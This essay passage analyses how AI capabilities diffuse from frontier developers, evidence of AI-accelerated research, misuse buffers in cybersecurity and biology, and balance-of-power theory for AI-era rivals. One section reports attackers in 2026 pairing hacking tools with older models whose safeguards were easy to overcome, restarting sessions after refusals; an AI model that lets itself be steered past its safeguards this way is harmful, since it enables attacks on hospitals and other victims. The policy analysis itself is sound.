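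This version leaves out copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds it by splitting the follower's progress into its own research and diffusion from the leader:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 11 percent in Gan's illustration. Copying speeds up as the gap grows, so if the leader advances at a steady speed, the gap settles at the size where copying offsets the leader's faster research. If the leader accelerates, the gap can keep growing. In Gan's scenario, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, and covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A follower six months behind on the same path would still be in the first half when the leader finished.

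Copying also explains why a follower doesn't immediately catch a leader that stops. Gan's follower starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from copying. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate a scenario, not to estimate how far behind China is.

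Whether b is positive is an empirical question. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add the direct effect of better algorithms on the search for further improvements, which usually shows diminishing returns, to their effect through more capable AI researchers. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1 percent, with human labour and compute held fixed. This is the same condition as b > 0. They estimate that to meet it, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the gain since coding agents arrived at 9 percent, which is below the threshold but rising.

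### Evidence of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's investigation, published two months later, suggests that the feedback is getting stronger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

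Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers. Progress comes from growing compute as well as better algorithms, so algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and compute matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, which brings the figure to around ten. Anthropic's staff estimate that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation, considers the figure of ten very uncertain.

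The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened its timelines because of the same report. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that Anthropic is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. The term means AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

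Their methods give dates more than a year apart. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure. Most of these methods rely on data from one company, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

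The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, which may no longer hold. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists late-November reports that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and introduced a 14-day wait on AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI had also called for slower development. Anthropic's lead would shrink if it paused while others carried on.

Faster research at Anthropic doesn't show that the leading group is shrinking. OpenAI and Google could be accelerating just as much, in which case the three would leave everyone else behind together. Finding out would require similar investigations at all three companies.

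### From a small lead to a single pole

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that even a small lead in AI would be enough for one actor to dominate the rest. On this view, once AI does most of the research, a developer's progress depends on how good its AI systems are at research, so the first developer to automate research can turn a slight advantage into an insurmountable one. This would produce a single pole only if research kept accelerating despite limited compute and slow experiments, and followers failed to copy the results. The leader would also have to turn its better AI into the power to coerce everyone else, and keep control of that AI. If it lost control, no human actor would be dominant.

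Limited compute could slow AI research, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and AI can multiply researchers much faster than chips. The effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute matter equally. If the elasticity is 1, a hundredfold increase in research labour alone makes progress ten times as fast. If it is 0.5, even unlimited labour can only double the pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but their two models gave conflicting answers.

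Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines Epoch AI's objection that inputs in other industries are often hard to substitute, so acceleration would last only until compute ran short. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which is some evidence against a tight limit today. A limit that appeared later would help whoever had the most chips. It could stop a clever company with little compute from pulling far ahead, while increasing America's advantage over China.

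*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research it produces, since a developer must train, test and deploy each new system. If each generation takes three months and makes research 50 percent faster, research can speed up about fivefold in a year, and a six-month lead is worth two generations, or a factor of 2.25 in research speed. If each generation takes six months, the same lead is worth a factor of only 1.5. Longer delays therefore give followers more time to respond before the gap becomes large.

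Rivals can cut a lead short by copying the leader's work through distillation, leaks or theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the model itself. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects such theft to fail once research is fully automated, because no human would know the important secrets and spies would have nobody to recruit. Both predictions could be right if theft is easiest just before full automation, while people still run the laboratories. The follower would then need to steal early and have enough chips to use what it stole.

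Software can improve without new factories, which armies and economies need for substantial growth. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) expect a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms, to concentrate power in one country or company. They expect a "full-stack" explosion, which also involves the industries that produce chips, to spread power more widely because those industries are in many countries.

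Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world examines whether economic growth alone could produce a dominant country. It uses the equation above with b = 1 and output in place of capability, because AI lets a country turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Without trade, the largest economy pulls ahead of every other, but trade lets the others pool their resources, so the leader then needs more than half of world output to outgrow them all. America has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take America to about 70 percent.

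The leader would still need foreign goods such as Dutch chipmaking machines. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, and thinks a leader could accept this if its economy were soon doubling every year or faster. The spread of technology is the more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside America, so the most profitable use of American AI would probably be to help foreigners build better machines, and the new industry would grow abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls, which would be an alliance rather than a single country unless one member could command the others.

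A company would find it harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on frontier AI and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital about every month, since nine doublings would multiply it by 512. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year just after human-level AI. A later note to the essay says faster growth is more plausible after a software explosion.

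**Coercive power.** If physical capital such as factories doubles once a year, a six-month lead gives the leader only about 40 percent more of it, even if the same lead makes its AI four times as capable. A nuclear-armed follower could remain a pole, as the Soviet Union did, unless the leader found a way to neutralise its weapons. Cyberattacks need no factories, so they may be the quickest way to turn a short software lead into coercion. But the leader would have to disable its rival's nuclear forces with very little chance of failure, and before the rival caught up or acted to stop it.

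## One frontier with capable systems spreading behind it

A leader that can't coerce its rivals may still stay ahead of them for years while its older capabilities spread. In this tiered configuration, the leaders' capability remains well above the level available to everyone, and that level keeps rising. There would be many equals if the leaders lost their advantage, while everyone outside the leading tier would be shut out if the generally available level stopped rising.

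When progress speeds up, the same relative lead means a shorter time lag, so the leaders can keep their advantage while criminals get each new capability sooner.

### Why leading and spreading go together

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that developers get more performance for each dollar of training as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. This improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, so a small company can copy last year's model. The *performance effect* is that every budget, including the largest, buys a higher level than before, so the leaders can build a better model.

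In the basic version of the model, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that efficiency gains reach everyone equally, and that nobody can use a model they didn't train. They then relax all three. Leaders widen the gap by spending more and keeping their methods secret, while theft and open release narrow it.

Rising budgets alone would greatly widen the leaders' advantage. Suppose efficiency gains triple what a dollar buys each year, and the leaders also triple their spending. Their effective compute grows ninefold a year, while a follower's grows threefold on a flat budget. The follower needs two years to match one year of the leaders' growth, so if they start level, after three years it has only the effective compute the leaders had a year and a half earlier. These rates are close to recent ones, yet open-weight models have stayed only months behind on average since 2023.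 Followers must therefore have raised their own budgets or copied from the leaders.

Plenty of evidence supports the access effect. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that open-weight models and their developers have multiplied faster than closed ones since 2023. According to Stanford figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. If the price of dangerous capabilities falls in the same way, it won't keep them scarce for long.

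The performance effect has held up too, since frontier scores kept rising while older capabilities became cheap. Whether the leaders' advantage lasts depends partly on how one measures it, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show mathematically. Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, which grows each year by a factor b for the leaders and a smaller factor a for followers. If both start at C₀, the gap after t years is

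P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

If P has a ceiling, such as 100 percent on a test, the gap eventually shrinks to zero. If P rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap widens by the same amount every year. If P has no ceiling, followers can close the gap only if P grows more slowly than log(log C), which is itself extremely slow.

Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so a cheap model will eventually be good enough. The other wants the AI to complete ever longer tasks and always gains from a better model. A criminal breaking into a badly defended clinic resembles the first engineer, and an army trying to outwit its rival's newest AI resembles the second. In the same world, a better model could therefore give criminals little advantage over each other but give one army a large advantage over another.

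### How followers catch up

Leading developers now publish little about their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that algorithmic advances therefore spread mainly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change companies.

Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without revealing how its developer trained it. A thief who steals the weights gets the whole model at once and needs only enough chips to run it. Open release lets anyone with enough chips run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that open release also can't be undone, because the developer can't recall the copies or make users install a fix.

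These routes often work in sequence. A second-tier developer catches up through distillation and its own research, then publishes the weights. The leader's secrecy has to work against every such developer, because a single release makes the weights available to everyone else.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calculates how several routes combine. If each route has a constant chance of succeeding in any month and the routes are independent, their monthly rates add. Suppose distillation would take 12 months on average, theft 24 and independent research 24. The combined rate is 1/12 + 1/24 + 1/24 = 1/6 per month, so the average wait is six months. Preventing theft lengthens the wait only to eight months, and even stopping distillation, the fastest route, lengthens it only to twelve.

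### The adaptation buffer

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep AI that terrorists could use for catastrophic attacks from spreading at all. The policy researcher Helen Toner replied in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that this confuses the frontier with a fixed level of capability. Governments can track the frontier because reaching it takes enormous data centres. But a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, gets cheaper every year until it runs on a laptop. Toner compares this to a world where bombs needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of soil.

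Toner proposes instead to use the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already described the aim of reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

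Suppose the lag is seven months and defenders need four months to find and fix the affected systems. They have three months to spare. If the lag halves to three and a half months, they finish two weeks late.

An average margin of three months is less safe than it sounds, because real times vary. Commey requires defenders to finish before attackers find a substitute and before any public release. Commey also assumes that each side's chance of success stays constant from month to month. Under that assumption, and ignoring any scheduled release, the probability that defenders finish first is the attackers' average time divided by the sum of the two averages. If attackers average seven months and defenders four, the probability is 7/11, or 64 percent. If attackers average three and a half months instead, it falls to 47 percent. The assumption exaggerates the uncertainty, because a four-month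 repair programme is very unlikely to be finished on the first day, but defenders with a positive average margin can still lose.

Toner proposes to lengthen the buffer by having developers delay open release and by improving forecasts so that preparation can begin before the capability exists. This makes Toner's disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation smaller than it first appears, since many of them privately want only a year or two of delay. The main dispute is over restrictions meant to last indefinitely.

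### Cyberattacks in autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), attackers paired automated security-testing tools with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, and the tools quickly tried all of a target's internet-facing systems. Some victims suffered outages, and attackers took control of others' systems.

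Many attackers needed little skill. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries. Loui said attackers were using older models whose safeguards were easy to overcome, and that when a model refused, they could start a new session.

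For older models, the buffer had ended well before September. Better tools had made those models more dangerous, a possibility Toner had raised in 2025. The lag between models therefore only partly measures the time defenders have. Resold access bypasses the buffer because it can give the buyer a current commercial model.

Defenders used the time they had. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned in June that AI could transform cyber operations within months, and software makers then issued patches at record rates. Martin reported on 22 September that attacks had not yet risen comparably (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). In October the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

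But a patch protects only those who install it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses behind the autumn attacks was new and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. AI had made finding flaws much faster, but many organisations were still slow to fix them.

Attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, so its release starts a second, shorter countdown. DIGIT reported an earlier NCSC assessment that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days. An organisation that takes four months to update its systems may be safe for most of the original buffer, then become an easy target the week after the patch appears. Rushing is also risky, and Johnson links some recent outages to widespread patching.

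The autumn attacks support Toner's emphasis on preparation, but they are weaker evidence about open release. The reported rise doesn't show how many attacks would have happened without AI. If most attackers relied on resold access, withholding open weights would have stopped few of them.

Another buffer may have just begun. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported that two AI models had solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. If open models trail by four to seven months, as the institute estimates, they will match this result between April and July 2027. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours.

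### Biology, where fixes take longer

A software fix can reach millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured first. Suppose a country needs two years to build up protective equipment and disease monitoring, and starts when a capability first appears at the frontier. If the capability spreads seven months later, the country is exposed for 17 months. Doubling that lag still leaves ten months of exposure, while starting 17 months earlier removes it. Forecasting therefore matters more in biology than in cybersecurity, as do defences that work against many diseases. Toner suggests broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine and stockpiles of protective equipment.

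In 2025 Toner thought the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If open models have caught up in biology as quickly as they have on general tests, that buffer may have ended.

Some biological capabilities may never have a buffer between the largest developers reaching them and others doing so. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised tools like this, which don't need much compute, could help people develop weapons. A small laboratory could be the first to build one, so watching the largest developers would give no warning.

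The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models running on local hardware have made it impossible to detect this kind of misuse or enforce safeguards. That is true of monitoring by the model's provider, but a would-be attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders whichever model the customer used, a physical checkpoint that cyberattacks lack. Screening may partly make up for slower fixes in biology if it is in place before the capability spreads.

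### Can the frontier protect everyone else?

The spread of weaker models may matter little if defenders always have stronger ones. Toner thinks this argument works to some extent in some cases. It is strongest for software, because a stronger model can find a flaw before weaker ones do, and a fix removes it for every attacker at once. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders can run many more copies, so they could keep an advantage in defence even if followers' models became equally good. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears the brush that feeds such fires.

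The stronger model has to reach the defenders who need it. When a leader restricts access, a state agency may steal the weights or buy resold access, while a small hospital has to wait. Commey shows that restriction gives attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. In the paper's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. Open release removes the defenders' disadvantage, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that they can adapt open models and run them on their own systems. But release also helps unskilled attackers, who had no other way to get the capability. Giving selected defenders early access is a compromise that works only if they protect enough of everyone else's systems in time.

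Even with access, defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when a break-in works, whereas it is often unclear whether a defence has succeeded. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a bad firewall rule can shut down the defender's own business, so a person has to approve each change. Even if a better model finds a flaw in minutes, the repair can wait weeks for approval. Martin wrote in a September article that the NCSC is building an AI defence system called Cyber Shield, although Chismon thinks making autonomous defence safe is an unsolved problem.

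Frontier AI helps defenders least when an attacker only needs to reach a fixed level of capability and no quick countermeasure exists. In such cases, even an enormous lead might not help the victims. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an excellent protein model that can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

Toner is also pessimistic about a world in which AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. Each buffer might be long enough on its own, but the same governments, hospitals and security teams would have to use them all at once.

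## Balance-of-power theory for two, three and several actors

A tiered world could have two, three or half a dozen leaders, and scholars of international relations have argued since the 1960s about which number is safest. Part of the disagreement is over the word "stable", which can mean that no great war breaks out, that no great power disappears, or that the number of great powers stays the same. These don't always go together, since three countries might fight for a century without any of them conquering another.

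### Two or many

Kenneth Waltz (2000), an American political scientist who had defended two-power systems since the 1960s, argued that competition is more complicated with more than two great powers. As their number grows, they become less certain of their relative strength, and it is hard to judge how strong a coalition is or whether it will last. With only two, each knows where its main danger comes from and can't expect anyone else to deal with it, whereas in the 1930s several powers hoped someone else would stop Germany. Each of the two also relies mainly on its own strength, because no ally is large enough to decide the outcome. The Soviet Union, for example, remained a superpower after it fell out with China around 1960.

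This argument assumes that great powers go to war mostly because they misjudge each other, and that each can keep up with the other through its own efforts. If one is growing much faster, seeing this clearly may only convince the slower one that it is running out of time.

Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, took the other side in 1964, arguing that having more great powers makes war less likely. With more great powers, a country that opposes another on one issue may need its help on the next. Each country also has less attention for any one rival, and Deutsch and Singer thought a country was unlikely to fight a rival it paid little attention to. Arms races slow down too, because a country has to match only the part of a rival's build-up that threatens it. All this assumes that countries spread their attention across several rivals. If five powers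 form two hostile alliances, as Europe's great powers roughly did before 1914, most of the benefit disappears.

More great powers also means more pairs that could fight. n powers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if each power divides its attention equally among its rivals, each rival gets 1/(n − 1) of it. Suppose the risk of war within a pair depends only on attention, and set the total risk with two powers at 1.

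| Great powers | Pairs | Attention to each rival | Total risk if a pair's risk is proportional to attention | Total risk if it is proportional to attention squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

So the attention argument works only if risk falls much faster than attention. *Nash-equilibrium Seeking Algorithm for Power-Allocation Games on Networks of International Relations* (2025) still describes the old question of whether many poles are more stable than two as "empirically underexamined".

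### Why three may be the worst number

It takes at least three actors for two to gang up on one. Randall Schweller, whose 1998 book is the main study of three-power systems, thought this possibility made them especially dangerous. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* (Motin, 2024) draws on Schweller's reasoning and tests a version of it on ancient history.

In a three-power system, no power can offset an alliance between the other two, so each has to treat any friendship between its rivals as a threat to its existence. A threatened power could look for another partner if there were five powers, and if there were only two, its rival would have no equal to ally with. The argument assumes that two powers together can destroy the third and use what they capture.

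Motin takes an example from Schweller in which A has nine points of power, B has six and C has three.

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody fights | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| A and B defeat C | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| A and C defeat B | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| B and C defeat A | 0 | 12 | 6 |

B and C both do best by joining forces against A, so Motin expects the two weaker powers to ally. The advantage is very large for B, but C gains only one point more than it would by joining A. The prediction for C also depends on how the winners divide the loser's points. If A offered C half of B's points, A would end up with 12 and C with 6, so C would do just as well with A as against it. C's main difficulty is that it couldn't make A keep such a promise.

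The historical cases are the eastern Mediterranean in the third century BC and China in the third and sixth centuries AD. Motin finds that these three-power systems were more prone to great-power war than systems with two or many powers, that the two weaker powers tended to ally against the strongest, and that when one power collapsed, the others rushed to seize what it had. The cases differ in geography, culture and military technique, so the number of powers probably explains part of the pattern. But three cases are too few to estimate how often such systems go to war, and none of these states had anything like a nuclear deterrent.

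Game theorists have reached the opposite conclusion. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, Wagner (1986) found that systems with two to five actors can be stable when one actor's gain is another's loss, and that in one well-defined sense the most stable number is three. With three actors, A, B and C, if A absorbs B, C can never catch up. C therefore has to help B if A attacks, and because A knows this, it doesn't attack.

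Theorists disagree about whether the third actor rescues the victim, joins the attack or does nothing. In 36 BC Octavian removed Lepidus from the group of three that ruled Rome. Mark Antony did nothing, and Octavian defeated him five years later.

In Wagner's model, the attackers' distrust of each other protects the victim. Suppose three actors have 100 units each and two of them plan to split the third. They would end up with 150 each, but if one got slightly more than its share, it could overcome its partner. Wagner suggests the American and Soviet conflict over dividing Germany as a possible example. A better ability to make binding agreements can therefore make a system less stable, because it lets two attackers trust each other. Similarly, inspections that let two AI powers rely on each other's promises could make a third less safe.

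### Coalitions and transferable resources

Ordeshook, Niou and Rose developed the most detailed version of this theory in a 1989 book. In their model, each actor holds some amount of a resource that represents its power. The only explicit rule in the chapter *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability* is that any actor can defeat a weaker one. A coalition with more than half of the total resources can therefore defeat everyone outside it and divide their resources among its members.

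The theory distinguishes two kinds of stability. *System stability* means that no actor risks losing its sovereignty. *Resource stability* means that the distribution of power can change only through differences in economic growth, so no actor can take resources by force or threats. A system can have the first without the second if every actor survives but some have to give up resources to do so.

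For example, let A have 120 units, B 100 and C 80. The total is 300, so any two can defeat the third. A and B threaten to divide C's holdings, which would leave them with 150 each. C responds by giving A 30 units.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| If A and B carry out the threat | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| After C pays A | 150 | 100 | 50 |

A now has everything the attack would have brought it, without fighting. B and C together can't defeat A, because they have exactly half of the total and would need more than half. A can't find a partner for another attack either. If A got any of the spoils, it would have more than half and could turn on its partner, and if the partner took everything, A would gain nothing by helping. The distribution will therefore not change further. The starting position had system stability but not resource stability, because C survived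 but lost 30 units, while the final position has both.

A threatened actor gives up the least by giving units to the strongest actor, since C would have to give B 50 units to get the same protection. But the strongest actor is vulnerable too. If B and C threatened A, A would have to give B 50 units and would drop to 70, below both of its rivals.

The political scientists Emerson Niou and Robert Powell had independently told Wagner about this kind of payment. He replied that it works only if B has no chance to respond. If B can make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete, B and C will both prefer to unite against A. C therefore has to act quickly or secretly.

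With more than three actors, some may be of no use to anybody. In the basic theory, an actor's survival depends on whether others need it, and its size matters only so far as it affects that. Suppose four actors have 100, 100, 90 and 10 units. Any two of the larger ones can win without the smallest, which can't turn a losing side into a winning one or raise anyone to 150, half the total. The smallest therefore doesn't survive. An actor with the same 10 units would be safe in a world of 145, 145 and 10, because it could give 5 units to one of the larger actors and freeze the system.

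Horowitz (2001), in *The Balance of Power*, showed that the protection can extend even to countries that no winning coalition needs. They lose nothing if threatened countries can count on some coalition forming to deter any threat. A small actor's fate in these models thus depends heavily on whether larger actors will defend it when they don't need it.

Niou, Ordeshook and Rose, in *Summary and conclusions*, argue that countries pursuing narrow self-interest can unintentionally protect everyone's sovereignty, and that both history and theory support this. Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, derived a similar result in a game where no outside authority enforces agreements. They claim only to have shown that a balance of power protects every state in at least one imaginary world, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory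 physics.

### Two actors and the power to retaliate

If there are only two actors, the weaker one has no third actor to ally with or give resources to. An actor with 151 units can overcome one with 149, so in this model two actors are stable only if they are exactly equal. Niou and colleagues therefore considered three poles more stable than two, the reverse of Waltz's conclusion.

But the United States had a far larger economy than the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and never tried to conquer it. The model's basic rule doesn't hold when the weaker side has *secure retaliation*, meaning weapons that would survive a first strike and could do unacceptable damage in return. Suppose one actor has 200 units and the other has 100. If the weaker actor could destroy 150 of the stronger one's units before it fell, the stronger one would lose more than the 100 units it gained by conquest, so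 two very unequal actors can coexist.

Secure retaliation also makes a third actor less useful. When conquest is easy, the third can save a weaker actor from the strongest, which is why three actors do better than two in the model. When each can deter the others alone, no actor needs rescuing, but three pairs could still fight, compared with one pair when there are only two actors. Actors that can retaliate also have less to fear from isolation, so Schweller's warning is somewhat less applicable. For nuclear-armed AI powers, Waltz's case for two therefore seems stronger than the coalition model suggests, unless advanced AI lets one of them disable the other's weapons.

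### Keeping an agreement

An actor can be safe from conquest and still unable to trust its rivals to keep a promise, such as one to limit training runs. Wagner warns that the balance-of-power game is quite different from the repeated prisoner's dilemma that scholars often use to study cooperation. Analyzing whether rivals will keep their promises therefore requires a separate model.

Economists usually explain it with companies that agree to keep prices high. Suppose n equal firms share a profit of 1 in each period, so each gets 1/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others wins every customer and takes the whole profit once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes any profit again. Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next period compared with the present one, from 0 for complete impatience to almost 1 for great patience. Keeping the agreement is worth 1/n + δ/n + δ²/n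 and so on, which adds up to (1/n)/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 1. Cooperation survives only if

(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The required weight is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. Each extra firm reduces what each firm gets from cooperating, while the reward for cheating stays the same. Adding a third firm raises the required weight more than adding any later firm.

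Players also give the future less weight if they think the game may end. Suppose governments value next year at 90 percent of this year, but see a 30 percent chance each year that a breakthrough will make the agreement irrelevant. Their yearly weight is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is enough for two players but not for three.

A "period" in this model is the time a cheater can profit before the others notice and respond. If the yearly weight is 0.63, the number of players that can sustain an agreement depends heavily on how quickly they detect cheating.

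| Time before rivals respond | Weight on the next period | Most players that can cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.40 | no agreement possible |
| 1 year | 0.63 | 2 |
| 3 months | 0.89 | 9 |
| 1 month | 0.96 | 26 |

Better monitoring can therefore matter more than having fewer players. But the calculation assumes that evidence of cheating is always correct. If honest behaviour sometimes looks suspicious, the players will occasionally punish someone who did nothing wrong. They can limit the damage by responding more mildly, but milder responses deter cheating less. A third player also makes blame harder to assign, because when someone breaks an agreement, an innocent player has two suspects instead of one.

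Cheating becomes much more tempting if it could win the game outright. Suppose a cheat has a probability q of gaining so large a lead that nobody can ever punish it, and it then collects the whole profit forever. If it fails, it gets nothing after the first period. The condition for cooperation becomes

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n)/(1 − q)

If the chance of winning outright, q, is 20 percent, two players need to give the future a weight of 0.63 to cooperate, and three need to give it 0.83. Five players can't cooperate however patient they are. In general, n players can't cooperate once q reaches 1/n, because each then prefers the gamble to its certain share.

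These numbers are too precise for real AI agreements. A country that broke a limit on training wouldn't immediately take everything, and renewed racing might hurt the punishers as much as the cheat. If the winner might lose control of its own AI, the prize is also worth less than in the formula. But more players, slower detection and a bigger final prize should still make agreements harder to keep.

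### Applying the models to AI

In the worked example, power changes hands but the total never grows. Niou and colleagues' wider theory includes growth, the costs of war and the incentive to attack a rival before it gets stronger. For AI, growth may matter more than anything an actor can seize. Suppose C has transferred resources to A, leaving A, B and C with 150, 100 and 50 units, and A then grows by 10 percent a year while B and C grow by 5 percent. After one year A has 165 units and the other two have 157.5 between them, so A can defeat both. If C had instead given 50 units to B, it would have given up more, but A would have needed almost nine years to outgrow B and C combined. An actor that gives resources to the country with the fastest-improving AI in return for protection may therefore help that country defeat it.

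**Hidden capability.** A frozen distribution also requires everyone to know when an actor has exactly half the total power. Nobody can measure AI power nearly that precisely. ChinaTalk's high estimate of China's compute, for example, is more than twice its low one. C could transfer too little to A and remain in danger, or transfer too much and make A dominant. This uncertainty can also protect C if A's and B's leaders are cautious enough to hesitate before attacking an actor whose best systems they have never seen.

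In the model, C loses whatever resources it gives to A. That is true of chips but not of software, because C could give A a copy of its model weights and keep its own. In the worked example, a gift of software that raised A from 120 units to 180 would make A exactly equal to B and C combined, and C would still have all 80 of its own. This is an attractive way for C to gain safety, but it works only if C has something that A lacks, and a follower six months behind would have little to offer. C also couldn't take the software back if A changed its mind.

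Allies who conquer territory have to divide it, and the fear of getting the smaller share can keep them from attacking. This fear doesn't protect C if A and B want to steal its model, because each can have a complete copy. But theft leaves C with its own copy, and thieves who already have the software have less reason to destroy its developer. A and B would still have to compete for C's chips.

An actor with the most compute overall could still be weak in a particular contest, because it must split that compute among several uses. *Nash-equilibrium Seeking Algorithm for Power-Allocation Games on Networks of International Relations* describes a game in which each country decides how to allocate limited resources. The game isn't specifically about AI, but a leading developer faces a similar choice when it divides its chips among research, customers and defence against hackers. Chips it uses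 to guard against one rival aren't available for outpacing another.

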